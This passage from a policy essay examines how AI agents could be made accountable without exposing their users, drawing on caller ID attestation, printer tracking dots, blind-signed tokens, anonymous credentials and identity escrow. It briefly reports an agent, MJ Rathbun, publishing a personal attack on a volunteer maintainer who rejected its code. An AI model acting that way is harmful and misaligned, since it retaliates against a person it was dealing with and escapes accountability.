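The grades are worth copying because they separate knowing a customer from having checked what the customer claims, a difference that a single "verified" badge would hide. A company vouching for a booking agent could give an A if it has verified the traveller's authorisation, a B if it knows who runs the agent but not whom the agent acts for, and a C if it is only forwarding the request. Amazon's AgentCore, with its one shared key, would get roughly a B.

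Carriers need to face a penalty for giving calls false grades. The wholesale price of a call to a US mobile phone is less than a cent a minute, so a carrier might earn one cent from a one-minute scam call. If the carrier actually paid, a $1,000 fine would outweigh that cent even if the FCC punished only slightly more than one false attestation in 100,000. In 2024 the US government collected no penalties under the main robocall and spoofing law. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September and by December had referred the debt to the Justice Department. A small carrier with rented servers and a virtual office may have no assets to seize.

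An agent scheme could avoid this problem by requiring companies to deposit money before they may vouch for anyone. The power to revoke credentials should also belong to a body that the vouching companies do not control, unlike the caller ID governance authority, whose board comes from the industry it polices. A public record of each company's false attestations would help too, since the TransNexus figures suggest that who signed a call matters more than the grade the signer gave it.

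Policing the companies that vouch is also easier than policing everyone they vouch for, and it requires less personal data. The FCC makes a similar argument for vetting carriers more strictly than their customers. Its database lists 10,872 carriers, while the country has 471 million phone connections. The FCC has nonetheless opened a separate proceeding on collecting more identity information from subscribers.

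Vouching for an agent is harder than vouching for a phone call. Phone numbers come from a central plan that determines who may use each one, but no register can confirm that a traveller authorised a particular booking. US carriers also answer to one regulator, while anyone in the world with a domain name can sign an agent's requests. Finally, an attacker can hijack an agent after somebody has vouched for it, whereas a caller's right to a number lasts through the call.

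Unsigned traffic is also different on the web. An agent usually connects to a website directly, with no old telephone network in between to remove its signature, but a relay such as the rented machine in the Hugging Face attack would remove it just as completely. The FCC can propose blocking unsigned calls because every call passes through a carrier that could have signed it, whereas people browse the web without signing anything.

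Caller ID authentication protects the caller's privacy fairly well, at least from the person who answers. The token identifies the carrier rather than the subscriber, and the number would appear on the screen anyway. The main risk is the origination identifier field, a meaningless string that a carrier can assign to a customer or group of customers to help with tracing. Industry guidance recommends keeping it the same over time. If a carrier gave each customer a permanent identifier, other carriers could link that customer's calls even after a change of number. An agent scheme could still allow tracing by using pairwise pseudonyms that only the company that vouched for the agent can link.

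## Deciding what the mark records and who is told: printer tracking dots

The standard for caller ID tokens is public, so anyone can look up what a token contains. Colour laser printers also attach an identifier to what they produce, in order to catch counterfeiters, but their makers told customers nothing about it for about twenty years. Since outsiders worked out how to read the identifier, people have used it in ways its designers probably never considered.

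### Reading one page

A typical colour laser printer covers every page with yellow dots about a tenth of a millimetre across. They are nearly invisible in white light, but under blue light they look black and a magnifying glass shows the pattern. The printer repeats the pattern over the whole page, so even a scrap can identify the machine.

The best-known pattern comes from Xerox's DocuColor printers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, decoded it in 2005. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the dots lie on a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, and each column stands for a number. A dot counts as 1 in the bottom row, 2 in the next row up, then 4, and so on up to 64. The top row and the leftmost column are for catching errors. The printer adds dots there where needed so that every column, and every row below the top one, has an odd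 number of dots. If someone misreads a single dot, its row and column usually both come out even, which shows where the mistake is.

EFF transcribed this grid from a test page that it had printed at a FedEx Kinko's copy shop in San Francisco (X marks a dot):

```
column  01 02 03 04 05 06 07 08 09 10 11 12 13 14 15
check    X  .  X  X  X  .  X  X  X  .  X  .  X  .  X
64       X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  X  .  .  .  .  X
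32       X  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  X  X  .  .  .  X
16       X  X  .  .  .  X  .  .  .  X  X  X  .  X  .
8        .  .  .  .  X  .  .  .  .  X  X  X  .  .  X
4        .  .  .  .  X  X  X  X  .  X  .  X  X  X  X
2        .  X  .  .  .  .  X  .  .  X  .  .  .  .  .
1        X  .  .  .  .  X  .  X  .  X  X  .  X  X  .
```

Column 2 has dots at 32, 16 and 2, which add up to 50. The number of dots is already odd, so the printer left the top row of that column blank. Column 5 has only two dots, at 8 and 4, which add up to 12, so the printer added a third at the top to make the number odd. The other columns work the same way.

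| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 6 | Month |
| 8 | 5 | Year (2005) |
| 10 | 127 (all dots) | The page was printed, not photocopied |
| 14, 13, 12, 11 | 21, 05, 28, 57 | Serial number, two digits per column |

Printer 21052857 therefore produced the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, if its clock was right. Columns 3, 4 and 9 are empty apart from their check dots, and the meaning of column 15 is unclear. According to ScienceBlogs, people assumed column 10 was only a separator until Peter Buck found its meaning in a 2018 thesis.

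The grid records the printer's serial number but no name. The serial number leads to the copy shop, which would need its own records, such as a card payment, to work out who was at the machine at 12:50. An operator label on an agent leads to a travel company in the same way. For a home printer, the serial number and the sales record may be enough to identify the person.

### A secret arrangement against counterfeiting

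Xerox developed the dots in the mid-1980s. Peter Crean, a senior researcher there, said several countries had been uneasy about letting the company sell machines that could copy banknotes (Tuohey, 2004, *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents*). Other makers followed. *Tracing Paper* (Anzuoni) reports that Japan was the first country to require such codes. The United States never passed a law about them, but industry insiders said its government had made clear that printers without traceable marks could be hard to sell there. The marks were therefore close to compulsory in practice, and there was no public debate about whether to have them.

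Central banks also took part. Armand (1995), who chaired a study group of central banks, wrote to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, that a system for tracing counterfeit notes to a particular copier was "already operational". Two years later the Japanese copier makers' association drafted rules for giving its decoding software to other countries. The US Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) passed the rules on to the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. Only a country's central bank or police headquarters could ask for the software. The official who received it had to promise to keep it from criminals, but did not have to promise to use it only on counterfeits. The country could pass the software on as it saw fit, and the association disclaimed responsibility for the consequences.

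That software belonged to a "Bitmap" tracing system. In its letter, the Bureau distinguishes this from an "Add-Dot" system, which sounds more like the yellow dots. Still, the papers show how quickly access to such a system can spread. The *Distribution list of the Tracing System* from 1998 records copies going to central banks or police forces in eleven countries, from Morocco to South Korea, in less than five months.

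The public found out about the dots in October 2004, when a Dutch journalist reported that railway police were using printer codes to investigate a gang that forged train tickets. A month later Crean confirmed the practice to Tuohey and compared the dots to a licence plate. Tuohey also reported that printer companies did not have to tell customers about the dots, and that anyone who tried to disable them would probably break the printer. EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* reports that the Dutch economics minister agreed that makers should inform their customers but did not require it. In 2008 the European Commission knew of no specific law on the dots, though Frattini (2008), in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, accepted that using them to identify individuals might violate those people's right to privacy.

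### How the code got out

According to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code. EFF asked its supporters to send in test pages from as many printers as possible, and its researchers printed the same page repeatedly on one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same while other parts increased, as expected of a serial number and a clock. EFF had worried that the code might be encrypted, but it wasn't. EFF's Seth Schoen told Musgrove (2005), in *Sleuths Crack Tracking Code Discovered in Color Printers*, that an intern worked out the pattern in about a week after EFF had spent months collecting samples.

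In October 2005 EFF put a free decoder on its website, so anyone with a magnifying glass and a web browser could decode the tracking dots on a page from a DocuColor printer. Snopes points out that three years later a Secret Service official still told *USA Today* that her agency was "the only U.S. body" able to decode the information.

The largest study of the dots came from the Technical University of Dresden in 2018. Timo Richter, Stephan Escher and two colleagues collected 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, and wrote software to detect and decode the patterns. They found four encoding schemes, at least one of them new. According to Moody, in *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots*, these revealed the manufacturer and serial number in every case, and the date and time for some printers. The team found no codes on prints from Brother, Samsung or Tektronix machines.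 Those machines may still leave a trace, because EFF obtained documents describing a later technique that slightly rearranges the dots of the printed image instead of adding new ones. Some of the prints came from a German research centre that had studied the subject in 2005, so the results may describe older printers better than recent ones.

The Dresden researchers also released a free tool for anonymising prints. It identifies the scheme a printer uses, then adds dots where that scheme expects them, so that the code no longer makes sense. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) presents the tool as a protection for whistleblowers, but it works only on schemes it recognises. When Anzuoni tried to decode pages from two Xerox printers, the tool found nothing, although Anzuoni could see the dots on at least one of them under ultraviolet light. Someone who relied on the tool could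 have believed that such a page had no dots.

The tool can also print patterns the user designs. The codes carry no signature, so a forger could presumably imitate another machine's serial number and point investigators towards its owner.

### Whether the dots reduced counterfeiting

No government or manufacturer has published evidence that the dots helped catch counterfeiters. Armand told Greenspan in an executive summary that the tracing system "considerably increases the likelihood" of catching them, but gave no figures. The copier makers' association also gave no figures when it called its decoding software effective, in a draft that proposed charging for the software. The Bureau's covering letter mentions the software's "limited usage". When Musgrove looked into the dots in 2005, it was unclear whether they had ever led to an arrest. The Dutch ticket case shows that police used printer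 codes in at least one investigation, but not how that investigation ended.

The one relevant statistic is discouraging. In *Privacy worries?*, Bray reports a Secret Service spokesman's statement that copiers and printers produced 56% of counterfeit currency, up from 1% ten years earlier. Tracing was already in use throughout that decade. But this share would also rise if traditional forgers printed less, and colour printers became far more common over the same years. The increase might have been larger without the dots, but nobody can tell, partly because central banks were redesigning their notes at the same time.

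We should also expect little deterrence before 2004, because a secret mark can raise the chance of tracing a counterfeiter but won't put off one who hasn't heard of it. Once the mark is public it can deter people, but they can also try to avoid being traced, for example by buying a second-hand printer for cash. A government that wants deterrence therefore has to disclose the mark, and should judge it by how well it works against people who know about it.

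Armand's letter also described two systems that would let a copier recognise a banknote and refuse to copy it. This prevents counterfeiting without recording anything about the copier's users. The nearest equivalent for agents is a delegation token that lets the hotel refuse a booking for forty rooms.

### The Reality Winner case

The public evidence doesn't establish that printer tracking dots helped to identify or convict Reality Winner, though many accounts treat her arrest as proof that the dots expose whistleblowers. Winner, a 25-year-old contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), sent a secret report on Russian hacking to The Intercept, a news website, in May 2017. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* states that the dots "helped to sink" her, and TU Dresden's announcement says they reportedly led to both her identification and her conviction.

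The official account, FBI agent Garrick's (2017) *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, doesn't mention printer dots. The Intercept, which the affidavit calls only "the News Outlet", contacted the NSA on 30 May and gave the agency a copy of the report. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. An audit found that six people had printed the report, and a check of their desk computers found that only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the outlet. On 3 June Winner admitted to Garrick that she had printed and mailed the report.

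The scanned pages that The Intercept published on 5 June still had the dots on them. Robert Graham, who runs the security firm Errata Security, decoded them with EFF's tool. According to Fortune (2017), they indicated a printer with the serial number 29535218 and the date 9 May 2017. In Errata Security (2017), Graham argued that the NSA could match these details to its log of print jobs and find out who had printed the document.

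The NSA could have read the dots, since it had a copy of the document before the FBI questioned Winner, and they might have narrowed six suspects to one. But the audit and the e-mails were enough to do that. The affidavit also gives 9 May as the approximate date of printing, but the print log would have shown the same date. EFF, which had campaigned against the dots for more than a decade, thought it "quite possible" that they played no role. However, Garrick wrote that the affidavit didn't include everything he knew, and The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) warned that the government's account contained unproven assertions. The role of the dots therefore remains an inference.

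The case is still useful for designing labels. The dots recorded only which printer was used and when, but Graham's method would have identified the person who printed the document because the employer logged every print job. An agent's label with a precise time and a session number could be just as revealing to anyone who also had the operator's logs.

### A new use, twenty years later

In 2024 collectors began buying what they believed were prototypes of Pokémon trading cards from the mid-1990s, often for thousands of dollars each. A collector who posts as pfm examined high-resolution images and reported, in *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*, that many of the cards carried DocuColor-style dots with "24" in the year column. According to Cardlines, one decoded grid gave the date 29 June 2024. pfm estimates that sales of the cards probably exceeded $10 million.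 Kotaku (2025) reported that the company that had certified the cards as genuine asked owners to return the suspect ones.

This was a good use of the dots, and arguably better documented than any success against counterfeit money. It also shows how little control anyone has over how a readable mark is used. The collectors needed no warrant and no help from Xerox, and the method would work just as well on an anonymous political leaflet.

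### Choices for an agent's label

The question of who is told is partly settled for agents, because the format of Web Bot Auth is public and the operator attaches the signature itself. But the traveller may know as little about what the agent sends as a printer's owner knows about the dots. A travel company could add a permanent customer number to every request without telling the traveller, so a rule should require operators to show customers what their agents send. Someone would probably notice the number eventually, as Jérôme Segura noticed Meta's unannounced signatures in ordinary traffic data.

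The law needs to state what the label may be used for and penalize other uses. Crean told EFF that Xerox identified machines only when a document was suspected to be counterfeit currency, but that was company policy, which Xerox could change. The separate conditions for unmasking somebody will protect people only if the label itself doesn't reveal who they are.

Printer owners could not switch the dots off, but they could avoid them by printing in black and white. A rule for agents could give people a similar option by requiring labels only for actions such as payments and bookings, so an agent could still read public web pages without a label.

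Designers should assume that everyone will eventually be able to read whatever the label contains. The DocuColor code exposed more than investigators needed. In Tuohey's account, the Secret Service read the serial number and then asked the manufacturer who had bought the machine. The code could instead have looked random and changed on every page, with only the manufacturer able to convert it back into a serial number. Investigators could still have traced the printer, but outsiders could not have dated a page or matched two pages to the same printer. Similarly, session numbers that differ from website to website keep the sites from matching visits by the same agent.

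A signed request has some advantages over a mark on paper. The dots show the same serial number to everyone who holds the page, whereas a signed request can use a pairwise pseudonym, which is different for each service. A stranger can also forge the dots far more easily than a signature. And a web request doesn't pass from hand to hand like a leaflet, although the website can keep a copy in its logs indefinitely.

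In other ways, agents' labels are worse for privacy than printer dots. Bray doubted that police would bother to inspect billions of printed pages, and reading the dots takes a magnifying glass or a good scan. A website's software reads and stores the label on every request automatically. Nobody refuses a leaflet because it lacks yellow dots, but websites can turn away agents that have no label.

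## Proving that an agent has a responsible principal without naming them

How much an agent's label reveals depends largely on whether websites can match their records. An identifier that stays the same everywhere makes matching easy, even if it contains no name. Cryptographers have found several ways to avoid this while still assuring a website that somebody is responsible for the agent.

### One agent's week

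Suppose a woman's agent shows the identifier 5D20 to every website. In one week it looks things up on four websites without logging in or entering her name.

| Day | Website | What the site's log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Clinic | 5D20 asks which antenatal appointments don't clash with a late shift |
| Tuesday | Bank | 5D20 asks whether a warehouse worker on a temporary contract can borrow 3,000 euros |
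| Thursday | Union | 5D20 downloads a guide to starting a branch at a depot with about 40 staff |
| Saturday | Shop | 5D20 checks whether the Setúbal store has a cheap cot |

Each row on its own could describe many people. Anyone who joins the rows learns that somebody on the late shift at a small depot near Setúbal is probably pregnant, short of money and trying to organise her colleagues, and her manager could very likely name her. A data broker could join the rows if all four sites sold it their logs, even if the sites never conspired.

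He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, concede that China's national identity system for agents has a weakness, since each agent carries the same public identifier everywhere. Services never receive the principal's name, but when an agent books one household's appointments, its actions reveal who its principal is. Flanagan lists other errands that people might not want anyone to connect, such as looking for affordable housing or checking whether they can afford to retire.

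### A different pseudonym for each service

Pairwise pseudonyms are the simplest remedy. The woman's software keeps a long random secret, k, and computes

pseudonym = F(k, the service's domain name)

where F is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to k. The clinic's domain might produce 4C19 and the shop's E07A. The clinic sees 4C19 again whenever the agent returns, so it can limit 4C19 to 50 requests a day or ban it. Without k, nobody can tell from the pseudonyms that 4C19 and E07A belong together.

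How well a ban works depends on whether the secret k belongs to the agent or to its principal. If each agent has its own k, a banned person can start another agent. He et al. admit that platforms face this problem under the Chinese system. If k belongs to the principal, a ban covers all of that person's agents, but the clinic can tell that the agent asking about antenatal care and the one renewing an elderly man's prescription work for the same person. In either case, somebody must stop people from inventing a second k.

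A registry could confirm that an agent has a responsible principal without naming them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in AI Frontiers, describe a design from an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An agent registers with a third party, which ties it to a legally responsible principal and gives it pairwise identifiers. A service may ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of an "agent profile", which could include the underlying model, what the agent may do, and who its principal is. Services would be justified in asking for more when a transaction is riskier. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start on this without new legislation.

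They compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a stranger but lets someone ask a registry who is responsible. A pairwise identifier, which is different for each service, protects privacy better than a real plate, which shows the same number to every camera. But the registry can link all of an agent's identifiers, and if services check with it on every visit, it also learns where each agent goes. The profile could weaken the protection too, because two services that see the same unusual combination of model and permissions could guess that they are dealing with the same agent.

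### Tokens that the issuer signs blind

Privacy Pass avoids the need for such a list. It began in 2018 as a way to spare people on Tor, a network that hides their addresses, from solving repeated CAPTCHAs. An issuer checks, for example, that a person has an account in good standing, then signs tokens for them without seeing the tokens. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside.

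The most widely used version relies on the RSA signature system. Here is a toy example in which the issuer's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33:

1. The agent picks a random token number, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The issuer checks the woman's account and signs the 7 by raising it to the power of the private key. 7⁷ leaves 28, which the issuer sends back.
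3. The agent divides 28 by the blinding number to get 14, which is a valid signature on the original 5.
4. The agent shows a website 5 and 14. The website checks that 14³ leaves 5, and that nobody has used token 5 there before.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the website saw 5 and 14. They can't link these pairs by sharing their records, because almost any other token would also have turned into 7 with the right blinding number. Real keys are about 600 digits long, so no one can work out the private key.

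Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how this could work for agents. When one customer of an AI platform attacks a website, the site often blocks the whole platform, including customers who did nothing wrong. If the platform let each customer obtain, for example, 100 tokens an hour, the site could require a token per request to prevent any single customer from flooding it. The issuer could stop trusting a platform that let its customers have too many tokens.

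A website that relies on these tokens can't recognise a returning agent, so it can't ban one. It can refuse a bad request, but the agent may keep using its remaining tokens. An agent also needs separate tokens for separate websites, because two sites that received the same token could match their records.

The tokens help most if the woman runs her agent herself. Web Bot Auth might then require her to show a personal web address to every website, while with tokens she looks like any other customer of the issuer. If a company runs the agent on its own servers, the tokens don't hide her from that company, because it sees every website the agent visits.

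### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential lets someone prove a fact from a signed document without showing the document. David Chaum described the idea in 1985. In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published the first practical system that let people use one credential repeatedly without contacting the issuer each time or making the uses linkable.

For an agent, the issuer might check the woman's passport and sign a credential that contains her secret k, an expiry date and the statement "bound to a verified principal". When the clinic asks for proof, the agent sends the result of a calculation that only someone with such a credential could have made. The clinic learns that the statement is true and that the issuer signed it, but doesn't see k, the signature or the woman's name.

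This kind of calculation is called a zero-knowledge proof. In one of the simplest, everyone knows a number g and the value y = gˣ (again keeping only remainders), but only the prover knows x.

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The checker replies with a random number c.
3. The prover sends s = r + cx.
4. The checker confirms that gˢ = t × yᶜ.

Someone who doesn't know x can prepare an answer for one value of c, but will almost certainly be sent a different value. The checker can't work out x from s, because the random r hides it. An anonymous credential applies the same idea to a signature. The holder also disguises the signature differently each time, because a constant y would itself be an identifier.

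Cloudflare describes two newer kinds of credential that would suit agents. Once issued, an Anonymous Rate-limited Credential (ARC) lets an agent visit each website up to a fixed number of times, without the sites being able to link the visits. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a hidden balance. The agent proves that the balance is high enough, and the website returns a new credential with a lower balance, or no credential if the agent has misbehaved. The website never learns the exact balance, so it can't recognise someone by an unusual one. But an agent has to finish one request before it can use the new credential for the next, which slows it down when it needs to open many pages at once.

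| | Limit rates? | Ban a repeat offender? | Check that a principal exists? | What the service gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise pseudonym | Yes | Yes, if the person can't get a second secret | Only if somebody vouches for the secret | Shared warnings with other services |
| Blind-signed token | Yes, through the number of tokens | No | Yes, if the issuer checks first | Recognising a returning agent |
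| Anonymous credential | Yes | In some designs, by refusing to renew it | Yes | Most of its record of what one agent did over time |

*Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a July draft by Rescorla and Barnes (2026), combines these tools. The agent proves that a trusted company endorsed it and sends a value that depends on the website's domain and the current time window. The value works like a pairwise pseudonym that expires. A website gives out only one credential per value, so the agent can't collect a fresh allowance whenever it runs out. The value changes when the next window opens, so a banned agent could presumably come back then. A longer window therefore makes bans more effective, but an honest agent that loses its credential has to wait longer for another.

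Rescorla and Barnes accept that their system can't support lists of banned operators or audits of what a particular agent did. They also warn that their draft has not yet had significant security analysis.

### What the cryptography costs

Cloudflare timed four schemes in 2025. Adding up its measurements for 1,000 requests gives these totals:

| Scheme | Server time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-signed tokens (RSA) | 2.7 seconds | 812 KB |
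| Tokens that only a holder of the issuer's secret key can check (VOPRF) | 0.16 seconds | 160 KB |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 289 KB |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2,008 KB |

Even the slowest needs less than three milliseconds of server time per request, which is trivial next to the computation needed to run an AI model. Cloudflare concludes that issuing and checking tokens currently takes a server less computation than checking anonymous credentials. Its figures support this for the VOPRF tokens but not for the RSA ones.

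A more serious obstacle is that, in every scheme here except RSA, the website must hold the issuer's secret key to check a credential. A credential from Cloudflare would work only on websites that use Cloudflare, so a law requiring such credentials would push every hotel towards a few large suppliers. Versions that anyone can check are possible but need more computation. Rescorla and Barnes avoid the problem by using a computationally demanding proof that any website can check. The website checks it once, then issues its own credentials, which need little computation.

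Evidence from real use is limited. Apple uses Privacy Pass in its Private Relay service, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches, but in both cases a few parties agreed in advance who would issue tokens and who would accept them. For agents, Cloudflare has published a demonstration in which an agent receives three credits and spends one each time it fetches a pizzeria's menu. This shows that the software runs, but not how well it would resist attacks.

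### Hiding who vouched

An anonymous credential can still reveal who issued it. If the woman's credential came from her union, the clinic would learn that she belongs to one. Mozilla (2026) warns that the set of issuers a person has credentials from could also identify them, as an unusual combination of club memberships would.

Mozilla's proposed remedy is a system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it began sketching with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May:

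1. A company that already knows the woman, such as her phone provider, gives her software an endorsement.
2. On a new website, the software proves that it holds an endorsement from one of the companies the site trusts, without revealing which. It receives a credential in return.
3. The website checks the credential on each visit and can raise or lower the access it allows.

An agent could carry its user's credential, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. Alternatively, the agent's operator could vouch for it. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a technical draft that develops the idea, notes that a website can't tell from a user's credential whether the user or her agent is presenting it. If lawmakers also want agents to disclose that they are agents, they would have to require that separately.

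Hiding the issuer makes it harder to judge how far to trust an endorsement. In caller ID authentication, the name of the phone company that signed a call seems to be a better guide to robocalls than the grade the company gave it, and PACT would conceal the equivalent name. A website couldn't give more initial access to people endorsed by a careful company, because the difference would reveal which company it was, so everyone would have to start with the level of access that suits the least careful company. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which a joint calculation would turn into an abuse score for each endorser without exposing any individual. That would restore much of the lost information, but the July draft's section on this feedback is only a to-do note.

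A rule-maker doesn't have to hide every issuer. Naming a large phone company as the issuer reveals little about the person it vouched for, and gives the website a way to hold the company to account. The issuer's name does need hiding if it suggests the person's health, politics or employer. Rescorla and Barnes allow something similar by hiding an issuer only among others that make equivalent checks.

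None of this is ready to be written into law. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss the design, but the list does not belong to a working group.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and the holder must appear to each service under a different pseudonym, which nobody can link to the others even if the issuer and the services work together. A state could, for instance, offer such a credential to everybody with a tax number.

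One intended use of a personhood credential is to show that an AI assistant acts for a real person. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, which makes bans effective because a banned person can't easily get another. Adler and colleagues still want several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person online. If a website accepted ten issuers, someone could collect ten credentials and still have nine after a ban. Adler and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise, because a spammer needs thousands.

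The proposal drew an objection in an August 2024 discussion on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, in which van Deventer took part. The objection was that an AI pretending to be human commits a different fraud from one pretending to be Alice, and that a credential that distinguishes Alice from Bob deals with identity, even under a pseudonym, so "human identity credential" would be a more accurate name. This is partly about words, but it matters for a mandate. To enforce one credential per person, an issuer must be able to recognise anyone who applies twice, which usually means checking identity documents or biometrics. An issuer that only certifies that some responsible principal exists doesn't need to check for duplicates. A rule that doesn't depend on bans could therefore omit that check, which is the most intrusive part of the system.

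*We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, a later article by DiResta, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, compares ways of recognising people. The company World scans irises, but some people have no scannable eyes, and nobody can replace an iris after a data leak. In India, failed biometric checks have reportedly kept eligible people from receiving food rations. Government documents are familiar, but they leave the state as the final judge of who exists. Other systems rely on acquaintances to vouch for a person, which requires no documents but may exclude newcomers and isolated people.

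DiResta also describes an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains popular charting software, after he rejected the agent's code. The person behind the agent stayed hidden. If the project had required personhood credentials, it could have banned that person and any other agents they sent. Shambaugh would still not have known whom to complain to or sue, so proof that a principal exists helps a service prevent further abuse more than it helps a victim get compensation.

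It is also unclear how ordinary people would cope with these credentials. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) reports interviews with 23 people in the United States and Europe, but 65% of them had a background in technology and 87% had a university degree.

### What can still identify the woman

The cryptography protects only what the agent proves, so other details of a visit can still give the woman away.

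Timing can link a token to the user it was issued to, despite the blind signature. Suppose a user's agent runs out of tokens, fetches one from the issuer at 10:00:00 and spends it at the clinic at 10:00:01. If the issuer signed only one token in that second, the issuer and the clinic can match their logs. Schlesinger and colleagues advise against fetching endorsements at the moment an agent needs them. They also warn that a website could deliberately delay issuing a credential so that it can recognise the credential's first use, and they suggest a time limit after which the software won't present the new credential. A rule could require operators to keep a stock of tokens, with little added burden.

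Payments are harder to make anonymous, because two shops can match the woman's card number and address whatever pseudonym her agent uses. A different virtual card for each shop would help, although the bank would still see every purchase. Anonymous proofs are therefore more valuable when an agent searches, asks questions or posts than when it pays. For the same reason, requiring agents to identify themselves only when they pay would reduce privacy only slightly, but it would also give most shops little new information about the customer.

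An agent that runs on the woman's home computer may show the same network address to all four websites. An agent that runs on a large company's servers shares its addresses and software with thousands of other agents. Cloudflare says this sharing makes it harder for websites to tell honest users from attackers. It also hides the woman well from everyone except the company running the agent.

Privacy also depends on how many other people hold the same kind of credential, and a dishonest issuer can shrink that group to one by signing each person's tokens with a different key. The IETF's 2024 architecture for Privacy Pass lists this partitioning among its privacy problems. One defence is a public record of keys, so that everyone can check they received the same one. The woman's software could also refuse to use a credential until enough other people hold one, as Schlesinger and colleagues suggest,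 though this would make it hard for a new issuer to get started.

### Borrowed and multiplied credentials

A person who controls many credentials can make more requests before a website detects abuse. If the website detects abuse only after 100 requests per credential, someone with five credentials can make 500. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore advise websites to trust only as many issuers as they need to cover their honest visitors. This conflicts with Adler and colleagues' proposal, because they want people to have a choice of issuers.

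People can also lend or sell their credentials. Adler et al. expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them to bots, unless services limit how many accounts each credential can open. He et al. assume that the Chinese system will produce a market in verified people, as earlier real-name schemes did. Under that system, someone who passes the identity check once can register any number of agents, so a fraudster may need to pay only one stranger. An investigator who traces one of those agents would correctly identify the stranger, who may know nothing about the fraud.

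In 2001, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed deterring people from lending credentials by tying all of a person's credentials together, so that anyone who lends one lends them all. That might stop someone from renting out a credential that also opens their bank account. It would do less to deter a person who has nothing worth stealing, and it would make an accidental leak much worse. Adler and colleagues prefer credentials that expire or require regular checks that the original holder still has them. A fraudster would then have to keep paying the original holder, making evasion more expensive, but honest people would have to repeat the checks too.

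## Deciding who may unmask the person behind an agent

An anonymous credential can show a website that somebody is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't help a victim find that person. Identity escrow is meant to do both. Most parties see only a pseudonym. A third party can trace the pseudonym to a person, but may do so only under set conditions, for example when a judge orders it.

Many operators already run something close to an identity escrow. A travel company, for example, can match its agent's session numbers to customers, and a court can order it to do so. No company can do this for a person who runs her own agent, so lawmakers who want to be able to trace her have to decide who keeps the record linking her to her agent.

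### Three ways to keep the link

He and colleagues, who built China's national identity system for agents, compare three arrangements. In the first, the user decides what to reveal. With the EU's digital identity wallet, for example, people hold their own credentials and choose which facts to show each time, which is called selective disclosure. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) considers this particularly important for agents in audits and contracts, where the other side doesn't need all the information and some of it could be dangerous to share.

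The wallet is a weak tool for tracing, because only the woman can reveal anything from it and she can refuse. She also can't realistically approve each disclosure if her agent makes thousands of decisions. A website could require her legal name before dealing with the agent, but it would then hold the names of all its honest visitors too.

He and colleagues also doubt that the wallet hides people from whoever issued their credentials. EU law forbids issuers to obtain data that would let them track people without permission, but the wallet's current credential formats contain an issuer's signature that never changes. An issuer that got hold of a website's logs could recognise its own signature and work out whose credential it was. The critics built a rival system, but the problem they describe is common to values that stay the same everywhere.

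In the second arrangement, the state holds the link and discloses it only through a legal process. Websites never see the name, and the woman cannot block a trace by refusing to cooperate.

In the third, several parties hold shares of a secret key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal a name. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The designer takes the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each party one point on it, with heights of 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the key. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could have any height at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers, and the parties can decrypt a name together without assembling the key.

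This "threshold" arrangement is the hardest to abuse, as He and colleagues concede, but it is also the hardest to run. A country would have to manage and replace keys across many institutions, and legitimate traces would fail if too many institutions lost their keys or went offline. The state would probably appoint the key holders, so their independence would still depend on politics.

| Arrangement | Who can reveal the name | Protects the person against | Protects poorly against |
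|---|---|---|---|
| User decides | The user | A state that wants a central list of agents and owners | Websites that insist on a name |
| State holds the link | An authority with legal powers | Websites, data brokers and other companies | The state |
| Several parties must cooperate | Any group of the required size | One corrupt or hacked party | A state that controls enough of the parties |

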